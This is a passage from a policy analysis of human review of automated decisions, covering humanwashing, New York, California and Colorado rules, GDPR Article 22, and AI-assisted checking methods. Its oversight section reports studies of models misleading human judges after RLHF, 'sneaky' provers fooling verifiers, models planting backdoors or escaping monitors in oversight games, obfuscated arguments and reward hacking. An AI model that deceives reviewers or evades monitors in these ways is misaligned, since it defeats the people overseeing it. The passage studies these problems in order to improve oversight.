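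Wilson and colleagues also argue that some laws encourage vague claims of this kind. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. This would have given firms a reason to mention a person without saying more about them. Wilson and colleagues criticize the GDPR's protections for solely automated decisions on similar grounds.

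*Humanwashing* makes an argument about incentives and language and doesn't count how many firms behave this way. Individual cases provide better evidence. In the Amsterdam case over Uber's dismissals, the court found that the review Uber relied on was little more than symbolic. The ruling established what Uber's staff did, but not why Uber set up the process that way. A firm may add a human reviewer to avoid the law, or because it wants a real check but then fails to pay for enough staff.

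The reason a firm's review is weak matters for enforcement because it affects how the firm can respond to a stricter test. A firm trying to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR can stop pretending that humans make its decisions and rely instead on one of the article's exceptions, such as consent, while a firm that wants a real check but has too few reviewers has to spend more or automate less.

### Deciding that the law does not apply

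Under New York City's Local Law 144, firms judge for themselves whether the law covers them. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. It doesn't require human review, but human involvement can put a tool outside its scope, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

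The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. If an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight and each of two interviews 30%, the tool is covered. If the score gets 30% and each interview 35%, it isn't, although the score may still decide who gets the job when candidates interview about equally well.

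For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The employers without audit reports, over 95% of the total, were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough influence to keep the tool out of scope. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance".

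The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. The ratio compares selection rates, so if a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.84. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have decided, after seeing the audit, that the law didn't cover them. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern, but the published reports aren't enough to prove it.

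Weak enforcement made staying silent less risky. The city's consumer protection department checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Colorado's presumption of material influence reduces this discretion by making the employer produce evidence that its reviewer worked independently. Firms can still dispute who has to produce it. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) who should be responsible if a staffing agency runs the AI tool and an employer relies on its output. The employer may not know how the tool works, while the agency can say it didn't make the decision.

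### How California's definition narrowed

California's privacy agency narrowed its definition of automated decision-making as it drafted its rules. Its first draft, in late 2023, covered software that makes a decision or helps a person make one. By November 2024, the software had to "substantially facilitate" a person's decision to be covered, for example by producing a score that the person used as a key factor. The final rules of 2025 cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

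If a recruiter gives an AI score a lot of weight but also reads each application and can reject the score, the final rules don't cover the tool, though the 2024 draft would have. An employer can now avoid the rules by paying for real review, which may be good for applicants. It can also falsely claim to do this review and hope that nobody asks for proof.

Business groups campaigned publicly against the broader drafts, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 to warn it against overreaching. The agency published the narrower wording the following month. Lobbying may have caused the change, but the agency had other reasons to make it. It had estimated that the 2024 version would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, and some of its board members doubted that it had the authority to regulate AI so broadly.

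Companies then used California's definition to argue for a narrower rule in Colorado. In July 2026 CCIA, a trade association of technology firms, told Colorado's Attorney General in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) that the state's threshold was far lower than California's. CCIA asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside Colorado's law if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even when that person consults the tool's output.

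CCIA also suggested asking whether removing the AI output would leave the result unchanged in "the substantial majority of cases". A tool can meet this test and still change the result for many people. If it changes the result for 10% of 10,000 applicants, it affects 1,000 people, even though 90% of the results stay the same. CCIA's suggestion to ask whether the person can disregard the output without professional consequences is more useful. The reported targets at NaviHealth would have counted against the company on that test.

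### Colorado's retreat from its 2024 law

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a broader AI law, SB 24-205, but replaced it with SB 26-189 before the original took effect. The old law would have required firms to assess the impact of high-risk systems, manage their risks and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new one drops these duties and focuses on notices, explanations, corrections and human review.

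The state changed the law under pressure from industry and the federal government. The law had already been through two years of delays and failed amendments when the AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that designing a model is protected speech. The US Department of Justice asked to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law. The governor signed the replacement law three weeks later. According to National Law Review, the lawsuit at least partly influenced the new law.

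The lawsuit mainly challenged the duty to prevent discrimination, not human review. By removing duties to examine the system as a whole, the legislature made Colorado's law depend more on people who look at individual cases. A reviewer may see nothing wrong with one rejection even if the tool rejects far too many people from one neighbourhood. An impact assessment would have been more likely to find that pattern.

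National Law Review notes that Colorado's new law removes two provisions that favoured business, the exemption for small businesses and the protection for firms that followed recognised risk management standards. But the new law's coverage is somewhat narrower. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the 2024 law covered output that assisted a decision and was capable of changing the result, while the new law covers only output that actually affects it. Unlike California, Colorado has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews.

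### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The rewritten article would state that firms may make such decisions if one of the exceptions applies.

The proposal's more important change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could make it. At present, someone could argue that a bank doesn't need to automate its loan decisions because its staff could make them. Under the proposal, the bank could more safely admit that no person decides, so it would have less reason to employ nominal reviewers. The customer could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

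The Commission presented this as a clarification. Companies that make large numbers of automated decisions would benefit, but that doesn't show that they brought about the change. The proposal is separate from the AI omnibus that postponed Article 14, and it becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

### Does agreeing with the AI count against a reviewer?

The most detailed public argument between business and its critics is about Colorado's rules. The August notice offered two standards for deciding whether an AI output materially influenced a decision. Standard 1 counted any output whose effect was more than trivial, while Standard 2 counted only an output that was a substantial factor. Both presumed influence if the decision was consistent with the output and the decision-maker had seen either the output or data the tool had screened.

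In September, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, asked the state to adopt Standard 2, and the October draft did so. In October, Crenshaw welcomed this but complained that the presumption penalised accuracy, since it would still apply to a trained reviewer who independently agreed with the tool. The Chamber also thought the presumption would weaken the incentive to have a person review decisions at all.

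Arithmetic supports the complaint about accuracy. Suppose a hiring manager and a tool each make a yes-or-no decision, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time even though the manager never relies on the tool. If the tool's accuracy improves to 98%, they agree in about 88% of cases, so the employer would face the presumption more often because it bought a better tool. The agreement rate also does little to identify rubber-stampers, because a manager who accepts every decision the tool makes agrees with it in 100% of cases, which is not much more than 88%.

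The presumption requires the employer to produce evidence but is not a finding of guilt. Only the employer can know how long the manager spent on a file or what else they read, and a rejected candidate has almost no way of finding out. An employer that fails to rebut the presumption can still use the tool.

Standard 1 also had the advantage that its first example of rebuttal evidence was a manager's independent judgement recorded before the AI output was available. A timestamp can prove when the judgement was recorded. Standard 2, the Chamber's preferred version, gave this less emphasis and instead listed the manager's analysis of other substantial information, the consistency of the decision with that information, and the manager's authority and knowledge of the subject. A manager who sees a low score before reading the application might meet all of these conditions while looking for reasons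 to agree with the score.

The Chamber had other objections to the August draft that deserve an answer:

- A small business may have nobody who is qualified to review a decision and is not a subordinate of the person who made it.
- The draft said that a full reversal indicates that a review was meaningful, which could suggest that a reviewer who confirms the decision has not done the job.
- The duty to explain an adverse decision would "functionally prohibit use of any system that cannot be reverse-engineered" to give reasons for individual cases.

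The Chamber, a business lobby, describes the duty to explain as a ban on certain systems. This nearly matches the argument that review requirements act as a cap on AI, but the duty would limit how opaque a system can be, not how capable. The Chamber's objection is also slightly overstated, because firms can often find reasons for a model's output by probing the model from the outside.

CCIA raised a problem with requiring too many reviews. If employers have to offer a review every time software changes someone's shift, reviewers may have so little time for each case that the right to review becomes a formality for people who have lost a job. This is a good argument for limiting review to serious decisions, but it doesn't justify exempting a serious decision from review just because a person was present.

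Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. In joint comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the rules a positive step but objected to provisions that firms could use to evade responsibility. At the hearing on 26 October, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams said that many of the draft rules would let firms "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained at the same hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare.

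The two sides also disagreed about records. The Chamber wanted less documentation of each human review because detailed files could expose firms in later lawsuits. In a comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers had considered. Thornhill's proposal fits the Chamber's position on the presumption better than the Chamber's own request does, since a firm that wants credit for independent review needs a record of it.

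The rules that the Attorney General adopted on 19 November only slightly changed the treatment of a manager's agreement with the tool. The trigger, as Staney quotes it, does not mention agreement, but a manager who goes against the tool still has an easier case than one who agrees with it. The adopted rules also consider whether the decision-maker had a reasonable amount of time, a factor the August standards did not list. Staney quotes Fisher Phillips warning employers that saying "a human made the final call" is not enough by itself.

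The state also rejected the Chamber's request to let reviewers use AI when they reconsider a decision. The Chamber argued that "meaningful" should not mean "exclusively human", but the adopted rules still prohibit AI from assisting in that review.

### Who takes the blame

A nominal reviewer can also protect a firm after something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the blame falls on a person who had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology and sometimes of the company behind it.

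A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a partial example. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was in control, and had recently reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

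Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention common in people who watch an automated system for hours. Uber's decisions made it more likely that a driver would fail, but only the driver faced charges. This does not show that Uber put a person in the car to take the blame.

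Insurance doctors who sign batches of denials are in a similar position, since they put their names on decisions that somebody else's software selected. They can refuse to sign, though they might lose their jobs. Colorado limits how far companies can shift blame to one another. According to CCIA, SB 26-189 restricts contracts in which one firm agrees to cover another's liability for discrimination. CCIA objected that this interferes with normal agreements between sophisticated businesses.

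### Reasons to review properly

Firms also have reasons to pay for real review, and liability is the clearest. Colorado's fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review. Suppose a proper review takes a manager half an hour and costs $25. If each skipped review counted as a separate violation, a firm would save money by reviewing properly whenever its chance of being fined was above one in 800. In practice the chance has to be higher, because a firm can usually avoid a first fine by correcting the problem within 60 days.

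The need for public trust can push firms in the same direction, or at least lead them to promise to move that way. In June 2025 dozens of American health insurers pledged through their trade association, AHIP, that medical professionals would continue to review every request refused for clinical reasons. The pledge doesn't specify how long a review should take, so it could mean a careful reading of the file or the kind of review Cigna's doctors did.

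Some professions benefit when the law requires their members to review decisions. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and the American Medical Association has opposed prescribing by AI without physician oversight. Doctors get work from such rules, and they are more likely to be paid when insurers find it harder to refuse claims. They also see patients harmed by wrong denials. Since doctors can gain financially from required review and companies can save money without it, there is reason to ask both for evidence about whether it helps patients.

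## Can AI-assisted checking extend what people can lawfully approve?

AI tools can help people check some outputs that they couldn't judge alone. The clearest example is a mathematical proof that a small program verifies step by step. On ordinary factual questions, AI help has made human judges somewhat more accurate, but not accurate enough to supervise a system that is rarely wrong. EU law seems to allow such help, but Colorado's new rules forbid it when someone asks for a human review of a decision.

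### Four ways to help a reviewer

The simplest method is critique. One model writes an answer, a second model lists its faults, and a person decides which faults are real. The person no longer has to search the whole answer for mistakes. If the second model flags that a summary of a medical file omits a penicillin allergy recorded on page 40 of the file, the person only has to check that page.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. In the earlier error model, the critic raised the share of errors caught (*d*), while the person kept down the share of correct outputs wrongly rejected (*f*).

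It is unclear whether AI critics will keep up as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models produce outputs that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Better criticism helps reviewers only if they can tell sound objections from invented ones.

A second method is to split a task into parts that people can check. In a 2021 OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a model summarised short passages of a book, then repeatedly summarised the summaries until one covered the whole book. A reviewer could check each summary against the short text it was based on, without reading the book. Only about 5% of the final summaries were as good as human-written ones.

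Splitting a task lets small mistakes add up. If an output has 100 parts, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing an error that the reviewer misses, there is a 39% chance of at least one such error. Parts can also conflict with each other, as when two clauses of a contract each look fine but contradict each other.

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier model to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model to play two roles. In the helpful role, it wrote correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the "sneaky" role, it wrote wrong solutions meant to fool the verifier. They retrained the verifier on these solutions and repeated the process.

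As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's. A clear explanation therefore helps a reviewer when the model is trying to be correct but may hurt when it isn't, and the reviewer usually can't tell which kind of model wrote it.

The fourth method is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018:

1. Two copies of a model each receive one of two possible answers to defend.
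2. They argue for several rounds, and each can point out flaws in the other's case.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or another model, reads the arguments and picks an answer.
4. If the purpose is training, the winner receives a reward.

The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. The first three steps are enough to help a reviewer with a particular case.

### How much debate has helped human judges

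The best-known early success was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues. Debaters who had read a story argued about a question on it in front of judges who had not read it. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

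Any of these judges could have answered by reading the story, so they lacked information rather than ability. A benefits officer who has ten minutes for a 300-page file is in much the same position. But a physician who reviews a rare diagnosis from MAI-DxO may be unable to judge it even after reading the whole file.

Debate has worked less well when judges have the same information as the debaters, according to research reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, these judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

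Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people, which provide some of the strongest recent evidence on human judges. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote a true and a false statement about each of ten aspects of every subject. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so reading a debate would take about two and a half minutes.

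Debate raised the accuracy of judges who started with false beliefs from 41.3% to 57.6%, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The five human experiments averaged about 100 participants each, so the 57.6% figure could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

The researchers also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Accuracy did not change meaningfully, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that people who use AI at work are often in this position, with one model's answer to accept or reject. A recruiter who asks a hiring tool to explain its ranking is closer to consultancy than to debate.

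In the consultancy experiment, the consultant defended the false statement half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have been right in 50% of cases. With a real system that is right 99% of the time, the same judge would be right 99% of the time. The experiment shows that people had trouble noticing when a persuasive adviser was wrong, but not how often that would happen in ordinary use.

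Combining several people's judgments of the same debate in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% for individuals to 65.3%. But when panels of similar judges deliberated, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. These results give some support to the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match separately, although the experiments didn't involve faces.

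Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one aspect of a subject improved judges' answers about another. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as a transfer of the benefit, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). The result is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer who reads a debate about one case will do better on the next.

The AI judges started from a much higher level. Without a debate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.9% of the time, and a debate raised this to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The human and AI figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers recruited people who didn't know the subjects and made sure many of them held false beliefs. Even so, a company that only wanted accurate answers to these questions would have done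 better to ask GPT-5.2 than to show people a debate.

### How success falls as the gap grows

A reviewer who can supervise today's system may not be able to supervise the next one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between AI models. A weaker model, the Guard, tried to catch or contain a stronger one, the Houdini. The researchers used four games:

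- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault that the Houdini may have planted.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

The researchers gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Houdini's rating is higher than the Guard's by *g* points, the Guard's chance of winning is:

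1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

| Houdini's lead in the game | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 800 points | 1% |

These are differences in skill at a particular game, and a model that is 400 points stronger in general may lead by more or less than that in the game. In the main debate test, stronger models were better judges but not better debaters, so the judge benefited more from greater general ability. In Backdoor Code, the attacker benefited more. Stronger attackers won more often mainly because their hidden faults worked. Once a fault worked, a stronger model was no better at hiding it from the Guard.

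Engels and colleagues also studied a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The gap at each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed. In one of their examples, a general gap of 500 points gives the stronger model a 300-point lead in the game. By their equations, supervising the strongest model directly would succeed 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step would succeed 43% of the time, and both would succeed 18% of the time. With two intermediate models, the chance of success would fall to 16%, so lengthening the chain soon stops helping.

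At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates for such chains were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate had the highest rate, but a judge choosing between two sides at random would also be right about half the time.

All the players were AI models, so the results don't give a success rate for human reviewers. The games were also artificial; for instance, the faults hidden in the code were often obvious to people. The experiments are better evidence about the direction of the change than about any particular number. A regulator who approves an assisted review because it worked on one version of a system can't assume it will work on a much stronger version.

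### Flaws that no judge can find

Some false arguments contain a flaw that nobody, including the opposing debater, can locate. Barnes and Christiano described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The opponent knows this is false, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. The first debater then divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts of each range in turn that it contains no factor.

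At least one of the 1,000 assertions is false, but nobody can say which without factoring the number. The opponent can't point to a specific mistake, so the judge may accept the false claim. In this example, the judge could run the quick test, but there may be no such test for a long argument that a new chemical is safe or that a large program will never leak data.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second model doesn't have to find the flaw. Their guarantee is theoretical and holds only if tiny changes in those estimates wouldn't change the argument's conclusion.

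Judges also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit, which researchers call judge hacking. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, a common method. After this training, people with limited time approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks. The models had become more convincing without becoming better at the tasks. The same effect would make assisted review harder if developers trained models on reviewers' approvals.

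The evidence on training models through debate is mixed. Carro and colleagues report that in a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, such training improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. In another 2026 study, by Kenton and colleagues, it led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than standard training on AI feedback did.

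### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics shows how far assisted checking can go. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, until then a central assumption in computer science, as The New York Times reports in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Fortnow adds that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

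3-SAT is the logic problem of finding out whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the choices. With *n* choices there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a method whose running time grows more slowly. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

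Lean's central program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The reviewer doesn't need to follow the proof or understand how the AI found it, and needs no more judgement for a proof of 100,000 lines than for one of ten. Even if the proof comes from a system far better at mathematics than any person, the kernel will reject it if it contains a mistake, unless the kernel itself has a fault.

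A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Compare these two statements:

- There is a fast program that gives the right answer for every formula.
- For every formula, there is a fast program that gives the right answer.

The second statement is true but worthless. The answer for any single formula is yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right about it. Lean would accept a valid proof of either statement, because it doesn't check which one the author intended. The reviewer must also check the definitions, such as how running time is counted, and confirm that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. This takes expertise, but the statement and its definitions are normally far shorter than the proof.

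Few regulated decisions have a formal statement to prove. Hiring and tenant screening, for example, involve judging who will be a good employee or a reliable tenant, and neither term has a formal definition. An employer could define a good employee as someone who stays for two years without a warning, but people would disagree about the definition, and nobody could prove on the day of hiring that an applicant will meet it.

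Parts of some decisions follow rules precise enough that a developer can prove the software applies them correctly. If a law grants a fixed benefit to families who earn less than €30,000 and have a child in registered care, a developer could prove that the software always applies that rule, but not that a particular family really earns €28,000. In the Houston case, a proof that the company had run its own formula correctly on the given data could have answered much of the teachers' complaint that they couldn't check the calculation, but it would not have shown that the scores measured good teaching.

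### Does European law allow assisted review?

Article 14(4)(c) of the EU AI Act comes close to providing for AI-assisted checking. The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A program that highlights which parts of a CV produced a low score would fit. A second model that criticises the score probably would too, since the list of tools is open-ended.

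The overseer still has to do the interpreting and remain aware of automation bias, which an AI checker can cause as easily as the original system can. A reviewer who accepts whatever the second model concludes is still rubber-stamping.

In hiring, a checker that evaluates candidates might count as a high-risk system, which would need its own oversight. The same person could perhaps oversee both systems, but would then have to understand both. Biometric identification requires two separate verifications. If two stadium guards use the same program to compare faces, one error in it could mislead both guards, so it would be hard to call their checks separate in any useful sense.

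The GDPR does not forbid tools that help a reviewer, but the SCHUFA ruling creates a risk for firms that rely on them too much. If a bank's staff nearly always follow the checker, a court might find that the bank "draws strongly" on the checker's output, which would make that output an automated decision. Article 22 might then cover both the original AI system and the checker that the bank bought to show that people make its decisions.

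### Colorado's bar on AI help

Colorado takes the opposite approach. The state Department of Law's August 2026 draft provided that "ADMT may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review". The rules the Attorney General adopted in November keep this ban, according to Staney, who quotes the words "may not assist".

The bar on AI help applies to the review that a person can request after an adverse decision. A recruiter making the original decision can still lawfully use a critic, a debate or a second score, though doing so could bring the decision under the Act. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's law covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, so a small charity's reviewer can't use AI help either.

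How much the bar rules out depends on what counts as ADMT. The Colorado General Assembly defined it to include technology whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. A critic whose output shows the reviewer why a rejection looks wrong would almost certainly qualify. But the definition excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

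A reviewer can therefore probably have a language model summarise a 200-page tenancy file, but can't ask it whether the landlord's decision was right. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a summary that opens with two late payments and puts five years of punctual ones at the end will influence the reviewer even if it contains no recommendation. The word "solely" might exclude such a tool, but somebody would first have to notice the slant.

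The Colorado Department of Law has given little public explanation for the bar on AI. Its statement of purpose for the August draft gives the general aim of clarifying when review is "meaningful", but no specific reason for keeping AI out. The statute provides some support for the bar because it requires reviewers not to default to the system's output, and a reviewer who relies on a second system may just be defaulting to a different output.

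Crenshaw objects that the review rule in the later October draft went further than the statute, which the Chamber of Commerce says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That account omits the statutory duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. But the Chamber has a point that a reviewer could meet all of these duties with a tool's help, as long as they examined the evidence and made up their own mind.

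The August draft was also hard to apply consistently. It let a review consist of correcting the ADMT and rerunning the decision, and it asked developers to provide instructions for identifying the main factors behind an output. With a complex model, identifying those factors usually requires software such as SHAP. A company might calculate them before the review starts and give them to the reviewer as background. But if the reviewer asked for the same calculation during the review, ADMT might be assisting in the review.

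Applicants, meanwhile, can use AI. The draft let a person explain why they wanted a review and supply evidence, and it did not limit how they prepared either. A rejected tenant could ask a chatbot to list the weaknesses in the landlord's explanation, then send the list to the reviewer. The reviewer would in effect have an AI critique from one side. The research supports this kind of help, but only tenants who thought of using it would benefit.

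### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The best argument for Colorado's bar is that two AI systems may be wrong about the same cases. If both learned from the same data, the checker may approve an error because it would have made the same one. The reviewer then sees the two systems agree and becomes more confident in a wrong answer, much like the radiologists who counted the same faint shadow twice.

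Engineers met this problem long before language models. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found the same pattern. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. But the errors of the more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies, so buying the checker from another supplier only partly solves the problem.

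Suppose a hiring system makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. A checker flags suspicious decisions, including 2% of the correct ones, and a person reviews only the flagged decisions. The person corrects 90% of the wrong decisions they review and overturns 10% of the correct ones. The table compares a checker that catches 80% of the system's errors with one that catches 30% because it misses most of the same problems the system does.

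| | Checker with different errors | Checker with mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 160 | 60 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 196 | 196 |
| Total the person looks at | 356 | 256 |
| Errors corrected | 144 | 54 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 20 | 20 |
| Error rate after review | 0.76% | 1.66% |

Both arrangements improve on the original 2%, so even a poor checker helps. But the employer sees only the number of flags, and the second checker raises fewer, so the hiring system appears to be working well.

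The case against the bar is that it limits review to what an unaided person can judge. If a model rejects a loan application because of a pattern across 400 transactions, a reviewer with only a calculator and the bank statements may not be able to tell whether the pattern is real. The reviewer can make a fresh decision from the statements, but the experiments on unaided reviewers suggest that it may be less accurate than the model's.

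A narrower ban would deal with shared errors more directly. Colorado could have forbidden reviewers to use the system that made the original decision, or another model built on it. It could also have let reviewers see a checker's objections only after they had recorded their own view, which would make it easier to tell whether the checker had changed their mind. A complete ban is simpler to enforce, because an inspector doesn't need to investigate how two models are related. But it also means companies won't collect evidence in Colorado on whether assisted reviewers correct more wrong decisions.

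### What an assisted-review standard would have to measure

A law that accepted assisted review would need to test the person and the checker together. It would still need the two rates from the error model, *d* and *f*, but three further measurements matter once a checker is involved:

- how often the checker misses an error, counting only cases in which the main system was wrong
- how often the person follows the checker when the checker is wrong
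- whether the person and the checker together do better than the checker alone

The first would reveal shared errors. A checker that is right 95% of the time overall might still miss most of the cases that matter if its mistakes overlap with the system's. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, isn't enough to measure this overlap. A second model may easily spot an error that a researcher invented, because no model would have made it. The trial in which traffic-light ratings from three other models helped physicians also used planted errors, so it can't show how the ratings would perform on mistakes that all the models share.

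To find natural errors, a firm would have to examine a random sample of the outputs that the checker had passed. In the second arrangement in the table, 140 of the 9,744 decisions that nobody looked at are wrong, or about one in 70. A sample of 1,000 would contain around 14 wrong decisions. The people who examine the sample need information the checker didn't have, such as a later medical test or a call to a former employer, or they may miss the same errors.

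The standard would also have to settle whether decisions the checker didn't flag count as reviewed by a person. If they do, a firm could claim human review of 10,000 decisions after a person had looked at 256. If they don't, the firm must either have people read everything or openly rely on the checker's measured record for the rest, which is process validation.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes treating the conversation between a person and a model as a series of checks, such as looking up a cited page, and bounding how often each check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If those bounds are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time.

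That calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If the same 20% of false claims would pass every check, because the model always cites a page that seems to support them, more checks cannot bring the survival rate below 20%. A standard that counted checks would reward firms for repeating the same one. A better standard would require different kinds of evidence, such as one check against the original documents and another with the person the decision affects.

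All these rates can be calculated only if someone eventually finds out which outputs were wrong. Employers and lenders never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, so they could count how often a reviewer and a checker agreed, but not how often either was right.

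## Should the law keep the human check or replace it?

Human review is often a poor way to catch an AI system's errors, but lawmakers may want a person involved for other reasons, such as explaining a decision or hearing objections. If the aim is accuracy, testing, monitoring and liability can often do more, as long as someone eventually finds out which outputs were wrong. Review laws are poorly suited to slowing dangerous AI models, which bills before the US Congress would restrict directly.

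### Nine reasons to involve a person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a law might want a person to play:

- corrective: fixing errors, adjusting a result to unusual circumstances, or countering bias
- resilience: taking over or stopping the system when it fails
- justificatory: giving reasons for the decision
- dignitary: treating the person affected as a person
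- accountability: being someone to hold responsible
- stand-in: showing that somebody has done something about automation
- friction: slowing the system down
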